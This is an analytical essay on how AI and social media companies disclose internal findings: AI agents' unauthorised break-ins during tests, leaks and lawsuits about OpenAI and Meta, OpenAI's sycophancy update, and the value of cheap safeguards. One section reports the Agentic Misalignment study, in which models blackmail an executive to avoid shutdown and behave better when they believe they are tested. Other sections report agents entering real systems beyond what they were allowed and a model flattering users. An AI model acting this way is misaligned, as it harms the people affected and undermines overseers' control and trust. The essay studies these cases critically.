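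OpenAI found the incident during a review of its agents' past activity, prompted by the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in Australia's parliament. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days after that date and 84 days after the intrusion. It told the government that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*).

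That explanation plausibly accounts for part of the delay. OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs and would have wanted to avoid false alarms. But it could have told the agency that it suspected an intrusion and sent the details later. The victim also had to investigate, and could not start until it heard of the suspected intrusion.

OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Services Australia didn't see it until the next day and didn't confirm the flaw, which it first rated as low impact, until 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it four days later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said Sam Altman had conceded that OpenAI's protocols "were not up to scratch" (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted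 that the inbox needed better handling.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six incident reports, which did not include the Medicare case. Under the framework, incidents that affect someone outside OpenAI go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible". A slower track makes sense because announcing a flaw before the victim has repaired it could invite another attack, but it also means that the public may hear last about incidents that affected people outside the company.

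The victim also wanted the breach kept quiet. After the six reports appeared, staff in Gallagher's office worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about it unless both sides agreed. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that its models had taken "actions we did not intend".

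### The tests run with Irregular

After reading about OpenAI's cases, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which models had broken into the systems of a total of three organisations (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

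The company stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, identified the three incidents on 24 July, began contacting the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The account included details that reflected badly on the company. One model had obtained several hundred rows of another company's data, and had continued after identifying the target as probably real.

Anthropic reported the incidents promptly once it found them, but it was slow to find them. The earliest dated from April, and O'Neill and Ghaffary noted in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that neither the company nor its victims had noticed at the time. The first organisation affected therefore went about three months without a warning from Anthropic, which admitted that it could have done more to review its logs.

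Google handled a similar problem differently. In May, its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a test run by Irregular, after receiving a fictional target with the same name as a real business. Irregular told Google in late July. Google informed the companies and federal authorities, but confirmed the incidents publicly only on 18 September, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal* (Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*).

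Google said in its defence that Gemini had stopped once it identified the companies as real, and had done no damage. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security flaws and report them to the organisation concerned. The comparison supports telling the three companies, but it is a less convincing reason for not telling the public, because a bug bounty depends on an invitation and Gemini had none. Other developers using the same kind of test could also have learned from the episode if Google had promptly published an account without the victims' names.

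### What separated prompt disclosure from late disclosure

The seriousness of the incidents partly explains how quickly developers disclosed them. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases fastest when models had taken credentials or private data, while the slower disclosures concerned a "low impact" intrusion and three that Google considered harmless. But in the slower cases, the developer judged the harm before the public could question that judgment, and in the Medicare case, before the victim could. On 18 September, Services Australia was still checking its logs to see whether the agent had done only what OpenAI described.

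Disclosure also carried different risks for each company. When Anthropic published on 30 July, OpenAI had already received the worst publicity, and Anthropic could present its own case as an "operational failure" in which no model had tried to escape. By September, Google was one of the few large developers that hadn't disclosed such a breach. A voluntary announcement would have done it little harm by then, though explaining the delay would have been awkward.

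Google's case is the most likely to have stayed private, because the company had already decided that it didn't warrant publication. The Medicare case is less certain, because OpenAI had promised in its framework to issue a notice eventually but had not done so when Albanese spoke. The attack on Hugging Face was public before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. Even without the announcement, OpenAI's own alert would probably have led it to contact the victim, but it is unclear whether it would then have told the public.

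Anthropic spoke first, but it might never have looked without the news from OpenAI. The order of events in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that each discovery led to the next. Hugging Face caught an intruder, OpenAI recognised the intruder as its own, and Anthropic checked its records and alerted Irregular on 27 July. Irregular notified the other labs at about the same time, probably as a result. OpenAI's wider review, which found the Medicare intrusion, also followed from the Hugging Face attack. Most of what the public knows about these incidents therefore goes back to Hugging Face, which was unusually well equipped to detect an AI agent, and to a security alert at OpenAI three days after Hugging Face went public.

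Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, a group that studies AI models' hacking abilities, said in Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (2026) that he suspected other top AI companies had had incidents that were undetected or undisclosed. Google's three break-ins had happened at least two months before he said this, and the public learned of them seven weeks after.

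## What have leaks and lawsuits shown about findings kept private at AI companies?

People outside a company can't detect a study it never published, whereas the victim of a break-in may notice it, as Hugging Face did. They learn about unpublished work mainly from employees who talk, documents that reach reporters, and lawsuits. Much of what has come out this way concerns OpenAI.

These sources vary widely in reliability. A leaked document shows what somebody wrote at the time, but the leaker may have withheld other documents. Former employees who give their names risk their reputations, but readers can't judge the motives of an anonymous employee. A *complaint*, the document that opens a lawsuit, contains only one side's allegations. A court's findings deserve more weight because a judge or jury has heard both sides. An admission by the company itself is usually the strongest evidence.

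### Research that stayed inside OpenAI

In December 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research suggesting that AI could harm the economy. Four people told the magazine anonymously that this reluctance had contributed to at least two people leaving the company's economic research team. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research, according to the passage beSpacific reproduced in *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

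*Wired* reported, citing people familiar with the situation, that Cunningham wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Cunningham declined to comment. The charge became harsher as other outlets repeated it. In Futurism's *Closed Book*, Cunningham says the team was behaving like OpenAI's propaganda arm.

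Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered the concerns in an internal memo obtained by *Wired*. He argued that OpenAI had to act as a responsible leader, and eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* presents his message as the company's defence. The memo is good evidence that the complaint reached a senior executive, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI buried a particular result. Without the research itself, outsiders can't tell whether managers blocked sound work or wanted it done better. Findings about lost jobs also resemble capability scores, because they suggest to investors that the product can do the work.

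Two former employees have made milder remarks under their own names. Calvin French-Owen published his reflections in July 2025, after just over a year at OpenAI, and Willison (2025) thought they contained details of its internal culture that he had not seen elsewhere. French-Owen wrote that many people there worked on safety, including on self-harm, but that most of their work went unpublished, and he thought OpenAI should release more of it. He was defending the company against the view that it neglected safety, so he had little reason to invent this criticism. But he didn't say that anyone had suppressed bad results, and much safety work is building filters and other tools, which may not produce a finding to publish.

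Miles Brundage, who led a team on preparing for more advanced AI, left OpenAI in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he listed wanting "more freedom to publish" among his reasons, though he also called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work.

Together, these accounts make it fairly likely that OpenAI keeps a good deal of research private. Only *Wired*'s anonymous sources say that it became more reluctant to publish when the results were unfavourable, and they were talking about economic research.

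### Warnings about monitoring

The *New York Times* reported on 29 September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. DT Next also ran the full article, under the title *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

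The newspaper's reporters saw messages containing the warnings. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures in response comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. Other staff said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. (The *Times* is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.)

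OpenAI has said that the leaders who handled a related problem in early July hadn't known about the earlier warning signs. If the *Times* is right, some executives had at least heard a more general warning. This looks similar to Facebook, where many findings reached decision-makers who then did little about them. However, the OpenAI employees were warning that the company wasn't looking closely enough, and they don't seem to have had a test result that it was hiding.

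### The account flagged before a shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence and banned it, but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Altman wrote to residents in April that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*.

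OpenAI therefore admits the main facts, but it is less certain what its reviewers thought at the time. The province's complaint, described in Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, alleges that the reviewers considered the user a credible risk and recommended referring the user to the authorities. OpenAI's leaders declined, saying the case did not meet a "higher threshold" for credible and imminent threats. The shooter kept using ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI says that in June 2025 it saw no evidence of an imminent attack, and that it would report such an account under its current rules.

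British Columbia asked to see the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs, but OpenAI refused, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. The company had given them to the police, but only after the shooting. On 21 September the province sued in a federal court in San Francisco, accusing OpenAI of negligence and of "aiding and abetting a mass shooting" (Narcity, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). It wants the court to order OpenAI to produce the logs. Survivors and families have sued separately in California, and OpenAI has asked for the families' cases to be dismissed, arguing that they belong in British Columbia.

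Privacy is a reasonable ground for not publishing one person's conversations, and the town needed a call to the police in June 2025. But the families' lawyers allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". If that is true, OpenAI had at least a rough idea of how many users were discussing violence in a similar way, which would be an internal finding about users. The estimates that OpenAI released in October 2025 covered suicide, psychosis, mania and emotional attachment, but not threats to other people.

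### What the states say OpenAI knew

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accused the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings". The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains much less inside information than that accusation suggests. Florida claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It makes every other allegation "upon information and belief", the usual phrase for what a party believes but cannot vouch for directly.

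Florida relies mainly on press reports, remarks by Altman and OpenAI's own publications to show that the company knew about the dangers. It cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give "advice on committing crimes", and the company's 2025 admission that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It also cites OpenAI's month-long experiment on loneliness with the MIT Media Lab. The 171 paragraphs of factual allegations cite no internal study of ChatGPT's users.

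A company that had published none of this would have given Florida less to quote, which is the problem Zuckerberg complained about in 2021.

The allegation closest to a suppressed warning concerns the testing of GPT-4o in 2024. Florida says that OpenAI cut months of testing to one week so it could launch a day before Google. It also says that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. One employee said, "We basically failed at the process." The press had already reported that remark in July 2024, and Fortune (2024), citing unnamed sources, put the testing period at nine days. If the allegation is true, OpenAI avoided looking for problems that a longer test might have found, so there would be no hidden result for a court to uncover.

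Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, arguing that the harms were foreseeable and that the company misled people into thinking that ChatGPT underwent adequate safety testing (Arab News, *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*). Arkansas, which wants $10,000 for each violation, alleges that the company hid safety risks (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*).

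The evidence that news reports describe in these complaints is already public. Iowa cites lawsuits by parents whose children died (HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts*, 2026). Both Iowa and Nebraska point to the Hugging Face attack (Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*). Kansas lists misbehaviour by AI agents that OpenAI "recently admitted" (quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*). The complaints are long and may contain more, but an attorney general who had obtained something like Facebook's slides would probably have mentioned it when announcing the lawsuit.

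No court had established the states' allegations when Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) appeared the next day. KSAT's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reported that OpenAI defended its protections for children and released some figures about teenagers. OpenAI said that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average.

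This shows that OpenAI measures how teenagers use its product, but outsiders can learn little from the average about the users most at risk. If 95% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other 5% spent 100 minutes, the average would be 14.5 minutes. To assess the danger of emotional reliance, outsiders would need to know how many teenagers use ChatGPT heavily and how those teenagers are doing. OpenAI may have good answers to those questions, but it chose to publish the average.

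### How lawsuits bring out documents

States often sue before they have a company's internal documents, because a lawsuit is one way to get them. If the court doesn't dismiss the case, it normally reaches *discovery*, when each side must hand over relevant material the other requests and lawyers can question witnesses under oath. The company may withhold privileged exchanges with its own lawyers, as Meta tried to do with the four documents about its teen research.

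In large American cases, a court order usually stops the opposing lawyers from sharing confidential documents they receive in discovery. The public tends to see a document only if somebody files it with the court or shows it at trial. Even then, the company can ask the judge to *seal* it, or close it to the public, and the other side or a news organisation can ask the judge to unseal it.

Florida's complaint draws on evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure, though that lawsuit had little to do with teenagers. Brockman had to read to the jury from a diary he kept in 2017. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that the board "did not have a high confidence at all" that it was receiving honest information. Altman described himself at the trial as "an honest and trustworthy business person". McCauley's testimony is stronger evidence than an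 anonymous interview, because she gave it under oath and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge it. It suggests that information may not have reached the board, but it doesn't show that the board missed a study of users.

Lawsuits are also slow, as these three cases show.

| Document | Written | Became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram slides (leak) | Autumn 2019 | September 2021 | About 2 years |
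| Zuckerberg's email about research (New Mexico's lawsuit) | September 2021 | Early 2026 | More than 4 years |
| Brockman's diary (Musk's lawsuit) | 2017 | By May 2026 | About 8 years |

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 and was still fighting over the four documents 33 months later, in July 2026. At that pace, the eight new cases against OpenAI would reach the same point in mid-2029, about five years after GPT-4o's release. OpenAI changes ChatGPT much faster than that. It introduced a version for teenagers in August 2026, and Arab News pointed out that the states' allegations might all concern events before then. The states reply that the new version may be no safer.

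A settlement can end a case before its documents become public. Meta settled with nearly every state for about $18 billion in August 2026, but only after a trial had begun. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) gives an unofficial count of around 80 lawsuits against OpenAI from states and people who say they were harmed. With so many cases, at least one is likely to reach discovery.

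### How close the evidence comes to the Instagram slides

A case comparable to the Instagram slides would involve an AI company's own study of its users, with unfavourable results that executives knew about. The cases below run roughly from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Case | What people inside knew | Best evidence | A study of users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Some teenagers said the app made them feel worse | The slides | Yes |
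| OpenAI: Tumbler Ridge | A user had discussed gun violence | The company's admission | No, one account |
| OpenAI: monitoring | Two employees thought it inadequate | Emails that reporters saw | No |
| OpenAI: economic research | Staff thought it had become harder to publish | A memo, anonymous staff | No |
| OpenAI: GPT-4o | Safety staff wanted more time for tests | Remarks to reporters, repeated in a complaint | No |

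None of OpenAI's cases is equivalent to the Instagram slides. The Tumbler Ridge case is far more serious than a survey result, and OpenAI has admitted the central failure, but the case concerns what the company knew about one person.

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about internal documents showing that Meta had allowed its assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). This rule shows what Meta was willing to let its chatbots say, but not what happened to the children. Meta's own tests of its chatbots, which have come out in court, also measured only the chatbots' replies.

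OpenAI runs the most popular chatbot, so more people have reason to sue it and more reporters are looking for sources there. Its prominence in these leaks and lawsuits therefore doesn't prove that it is more secretive than Anthropic, Google or xAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has often criticised its safety record, told the *Times* that the company seemed to have had very bad security, but that other AI companies weren't much better.

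AI companies may never have done a study like Instagram's, or they may have done one that nobody has leaked. The Instagram slides stayed inside Facebook for about two years, so a similar study that an AI company finished in 2025 could easily still be private.

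## When is weak or artificial evidence a good reason not to act?

A company can disclose an unfavourable result and still avoid acting on it by arguing that the study was too preliminary or the test too unlike real use. Both arguments are often right, and a company that redesigned its product after every worrying pilot study would make many pointless changes. But every study has weaknesses, so a company that doesn't want to act can nearly always find a reason not to.

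### Meta's objections to the Instagram coverage

In September 2021 Meta made four main objections to the *Journal*'s account of its teen research. Raychoudhury wrote that some findings came from only 40 teenagers, that the surveys recorded what teenagers said about themselves, that the research had not measured cause and effect, and that the newspaper had left out answers favourable to Instagram.

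The objection about sample size is sound for the 40 teenagers. Meta had recruited them because they were already struggling, so their answers couldn't show how common a problem was. It is weaker against the surveys. Even the "one in three teen girls" figure, which came from fewer than 150 respondents, has a sampling error of only about 8 percentage points either way. The true share could have been a quarter or two-fifths, and Meta had reason to worry about either. (This assumes that the girls who answered were typical of those with body image problems, which the survey couldn't guarantee.)

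Meta was right that the surveys couldn't establish cause, because they relied on self-reports. A teenager knows better than anyone whether she feels bad about her body, but she may blame Instagram for a feeling she would have had anyway because of school.

The complaint about the missing favourable answers was also fair, because readers needed the full results. Among girls who had struggled with suicidal thoughts and self-harm, 38% said Instagram made things better, 49% said it had no impact, and the remaining 13% said it made things worse. But the 38% are not a reason to ignore the 13%, because Meta could try to fix whatever was hurting those girls without taking anything away from the girls who said Instagram helped.

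Raychoudhury did not apply her objections evenly. She wrote that the research showed Instagram "helps many teens who are struggling", and pointed out that 346 American teenagers said Instagram made them feel better about their lives, while 137 said it made them feel worse. Her claim that Instagram helps is also a claim about cause, and it rests on the same self-reports, which cannot show a benefit if they are too weak to show harm.

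Some of the researchers were angry about the critical notes that Meta added to their slides. *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), filed for school districts suing Meta and other social media companies, quotes their messages and testimony. One researcher wrote that the company was "throwing us under the bus and making us sound incompetent". Another employee accepted that Meta had to dispute the causal claim in public, but asked why it was so hard, internally, to take responsibility for bad experiences that the company could do more to limit. That distinction seems right. Saying that Instagram caused depression required strong evidence, but Meta needed much less to justify working on the problem.

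### Project Mercury

Meta had tried to get better evidence. In late 2019 its researchers designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, in which they would ask a randomly chosen group of people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while others carried on as usual. They planned to run it with help from the research firm Nielsen and to combine surveys with the apps' logs and data on how participants used their phones.

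Random assignment addresses the main weakness of the Instagram surveys, because the two groups should differ only in whether they were asked to quit. According to the school districts' lawyers, Meta's staff called the project one of their first causal approaches to studying how Facebook affects people's lives, and thought it "much higher quality" than outside research.

The team first ran a pilot, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project, and the public learned about it in November 2025 from the school districts' court filing. The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) noted that the documents behind the filing were not public at the time. The lawyers described the pilot without giving the number of participants or the size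 of the improvement, so outsiders can't judge how strong the result was.

Internally, Meta attributed the participants' answers to "the existing media narrative around the company". Its spokesman Andy Stone made the same point after the filing. In a post that Fast Company quoted, he wrote that the study had found an improvement in people who already thought Facebook was harming them. He also said that the researchers had designed the study to overcome such expectations and had used the pilot to check whether the design worked. LegalReader reported him as saying that it had not, "and that is the reason this study did not continue".

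Expectations are a problem for experiments that ask people to quit Facebook. In a drug trial, researchers can give half the patients a dummy pill so that nobody knows who is taking the drug, but people who quit Facebook know they have quit. Someone who has read for years that the app is harmful may expect to feel better without it, and that expectation may lead them to report feeling better in a survey. Random assignment doesn't remove this bias, because only the group that quits has a reason to expect a change.

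Meta's explanation holds only if expectations account for most of the improvement. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, doubted this at the time and asked whether it was "really possible to claim that the effect is all due to media conditioning/perception". Another employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Researchers can test the explanation by asking people beforehand whether they expect to feel better. If those who expect no change improve just as much, expectations are probably not the reason. Stone's statement implies that somebody at Meta checked, but he didn't say how.

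In December 2020, a few months after the pilot, senators asked in writing whether Facebook could determine if greater use by teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression or anxiety. Meta answered "No" to both. The school districts' lawyers call this a lie. Read narrowly, the answer is easier to defend than they suggest, because the pilot measured what happened when people quit Facebook, and the senators asked about heavier use by girls. But a senator reading only "No" would not have guessed that Meta had any relevant evidence. Meta could have described the pilot and explained why it distrusted the result.

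If the results were bad and Meta kept them private until they leaked, one employee asked, would it look like the tobacco companies that had known cigarettes were harmful?

### OpenAI's sycophancy update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive plans. OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in a 2 May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

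The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard automated tests, and the results looked good. It also ran an *A/B test*, in which a small share of users received the new version and the company compared their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of them named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI did not test for it when deciding whether a model was ready. The company trusted the good test results over the testers' vague unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

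People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model should do well in an A/B test, and so should an improved one. A good score therefore did little to show which of the two OpenAI had built. The *New York Times* investigation of ChatGPT users who lost touch with reality also reported that people came back to the new version more often, but either flattery or improvement could explain that too. The testers' impressions were imprecise, but they bore directly on whether the model was sycophantic.

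OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to add tests for sycophancy and to let some users try new versions early and comment on them. This is a sensible response to the failure. Waiting would also have done little harm, because users would have kept the previous version for a few more weeks.

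### Meta's tests of an unreleased chatbot

AI companies can also argue that the harm happened only in a test, a defence Facebook could rarely use. Meta used it in February 2026, when New Mexico presented the company's internal red-teaming results at trial. According to Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), testers had tried to get a chatbot product to break Meta's rules on what it could say to minors. It did so in about 67% of tests on child sexual exploitation, 64% of those on sexual crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 55% of those on suicide and self-harm.

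These percentages don't measure how often a teenager would have received a harmful reply, because red-teamers choose prompts they expect to cause trouble. If one teenage conversation in 1,000 resembled the testers' prompts and the chatbot failed in two-thirds of those, about one conversation in 1,500 would go wrong. That could still be many conversations for a product with millions of users.

Meta replied that the test results were why it never released the product. If so, the company acted as it should have by looking for a problem and not launching when it found one. Punishing it for the results would give other companies a reason to test less. New Mexico's figures are therefore poor evidence that Meta ignored a danger.

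The defence that a product never reached the public applies only to that product, so the test results still raise a question about the chatbots that Meta had released. Teenagers were already using some of them, and the internal rules that allowed romantic roleplay with children applied to real products. To know whether testing protected anyone, outsiders would need the results of the same tests on a version that Meta launched, and the failure rate it considered acceptable.

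### Invented companies and real break-ins

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study by Lynch, Wright and colleagues of how AI agents behave when their instructions or their own survival conflict with what their employer wants. The researchers tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model with control of a company's email learns that an executive called Kyle plans to shut it down that afternoon, and finds messages showing that he is having an affair. The researchers recorded whether the model tried to blackmail him.

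Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models almost never did, which suggests that they were responding to those pressures and not just to the compromising information. Instructions forbidding such behaviour reduced it considerably but did not stop it.

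Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the scenario was artificial. They had written it so that the model had few other ways to save itself, and had put the important facts close together, which may have hinted that the model was supposed to use them. They also said they knew of no case like this in real use. The 96% therefore doesn't estimate how often office assistants blackmail people, but it does show that a model with ordinary safety training could choose blackmail without anyone asking it to, which would be useful to know before giving a similar model access to a company's email.

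The break-ins of 2026 weaken the argument that agents misbehave only in fictional scenarios. Most of the models involved were taking tests of hacking ability, so they were supposed to be attacking something. But the agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal was researching public spending on medicine, so its case is more worrying evidence of how an agent might behave in ordinary work.

None of these events confirms the blackmail result. As far as the public record shows, the agents were pursuing the tasks they had been given, and none was trying to avoid being replaced. The incidents make it more plausible that agents will violate limits their developers care about, but they are weak evidence about whether a model would threaten a person. They also don't show how often agents behave this way in everyday use, because they all happened during tests.

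A model's behaviour in a test is also hard to interpret if the model suspects that it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real before it acted. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of runs where it said the situation was real, and in under 7% of runs where it said it was a test. If models behave better when they think they are being tested, test results will make them look safer than they are.

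The test could also exaggerate the danger, because a model that recognises a contrived story might play the villain if the story seems to call for one. The Opus 4 result counts against this explanation, at least for that model, though what a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour.

Anthropic's models attacked real systems after Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation. A developer might argue that a model acted badly only because it thought nothing was real, but a model can be wrong about that. Models seem to react differently when they discover the truth. Google says Gemini stopped, while one of Anthropic's models carried on.

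### When a cheap safeguard is worth it

A company can act sensibly on evidence that would not convince a scientist. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that a new feature does serious harm, and runs a small study. The study has a 60% chance of an unfavourable result if the feature is harmful and a 20% chance if it is harmless, so an unfavourable result is three times as likely if the harm is real.

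Of 100 hypothetical companies in this position, 20 have a harmful feature, and 12 of those get an unfavourable result. The other 80 have a harmless feature, but 16 of them also get an unfavourable result. So 12 of the 28 companies with an unfavourable result, or about 43%, have a harmful feature.

Suppose also that a safeguard costs 30 and prevents a loss of 100 if the harm is real. The company should then buy it whenever the chance of harm is above 30%. Before the study, the safeguard would have prevented an average loss of 20, so it wasn't worth buying. After the unfavourable result, it would prevent an average loss of 43, so it is worth buying.

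Sixteen of the 28 companies will have paid for a safeguard they did not need, but together the 28 spend 840 and prevent losses of 1,200. The study gives a false alarm for 20% of harmless features, well above the 5% limit that researchers normally try to meet. A study this weak still justifies the safeguard, though it would not justify a public claim that the feature causes harm.

The example also helps assess Meta's argument about expectations. If participants expect to feel better without a product, a study may give an unfavourable result even when the product is harmless. Suppose this happens with 50% of harmless features instead of 20%. Then 40 of the 80 harmless features get a bad result, along with 12 of the 20 harmful ones, so a feature with a bad result has only a 23% chance of being harmful.

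| What the company knows | Chance of harm | Average loss prevented | Worth paying 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No study yet | 20% | 20 | No |
| Unfavourable result, 20% false alarms | 43% | 43 | Yes |
| Unfavourable result, 50% false alarms | 23% | 23 | No |
| Favourable result, 20% false alarms | 11% | 11 | No |

Bias can therefore be a good reason not to act, but only if it is large enough to change the decision. In this example, that happens when the false alarm rate passes 35%. A company that dismisses a study as biased should be able to estimate how often a harmless product would have produced the same result, which is close to what Clegg was asking.

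Whether a safeguard is worth buying also depends on how well it works. If it prevents only half the loss, it saves about 21 on average after the unfavourable result, which is less than its cost of 30. Instagram's trial of hiding "like" counts, for example, tested a plausible remedy that didn't measurably help. The calculation also depends on whose losses the company counts. A company that bears only half the loss gains 21 from a fully effective safeguard and may decline to buy it, even though its users would gain more than the safeguard costs.

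Some safeguards for AI agents take little effort compared with the damage they could prevent. Lynch and colleagues recommended that a person approve any action with irreversible consequences, and that companies limit the information an agent can see. Before a hacking test, a developer can confirm that the model has no internet access. An artificial study is enough to justify precautions like these, although it might not justify withdrawing a useful product.

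### Two tests of good faith

A company that sincerely thinks its evidence is too weak should usually want better evidence. In the example, a company with an unfavourable result has a 57% chance of wasting 30 on a safeguard. A study that settled the question would be worth up to 17, as long as the answer came quickly or the company kept the safeguard in place while it waited.

Meta's record on this is mixed. It ended Project Mercury after the pilot, when it might instead have redesigned the study to account for participants' expectations. If Sattizahn is right that lawyers rejected entire virtual reality studies because knowing the results would be "risky", Meta had little basis for complaining that the evidence on that subject was weak.

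But Meta also helped outside academics run a much larger experiment before the 2020 US election. Some participants stayed off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and others for only the first week. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow et al., 2025) reports that the six-week group felt slightly better than the one-week group, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. An improvement of 0.06 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

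This counts in Meta's favour, because Meta supported a better study and the average effect was so small. However, the project was mainly about politics, and the results on mood appeared more than four years after the experiment. Participants still knew whether they had quit, and a small average can hide a larger effect on a minority. The result was in the same direction as in the pilot that Meta had dismissed.

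It also matters whether a company treats weak favourable evidence in the same way. Meta's surveys of "problematic use" suggest that it did not. In 2019 Meta published a rate of about 3% and presented it as an upper limit. According to *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment*, the figures given to Zuckerberg were 3.1% for severe problems and another 55% for mild ones. Later that year, Meta's researchers revised their questions to follow standard practice in mental health research, surveyed 42,000 people in several countries and got a rate of 12.5%. The lawyers say that Meta never published this result. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the lower one was wrong. But if the revised questions were better, the estimate Meta published was both weaker and more flattering.

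Meta has made a similar argument in court. Twenty-nine states accused it of deceiving the public about whether its apps were addictive. Meta replied that the science of social media addiction was unsettled, so its executives could not have known that their denials were false. The judge left that dispute for trial in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), without deciding whether the statements were false. She cited evidence that executives had seen internal research on problematic use. Unsettled science is a good reason to say "we don't know", but a much worse reason to tell Congress, as Mosseri did in 2021, "I don't believe the research suggests that our products are addictive."

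OpenAI made the same mistake with its April 2025 update, when it trusted an A/B test that could not detect the problem and discounted testers who had noticed something wrong. But it admitted the error within days and promised better tests.

Companies can make these judgments easier to check by writing down, before a study starts, which results would lead them to act, continue or stop. Stone's account of Project Mercury would be much more convincing if Meta had a document from before the pilot setting out how it planned to tell whether expectations had distorted the answers. Such a document may exist, since Stone described the pilot as a planned stage of the study. Meta could publish it without revealing anything about the participants.

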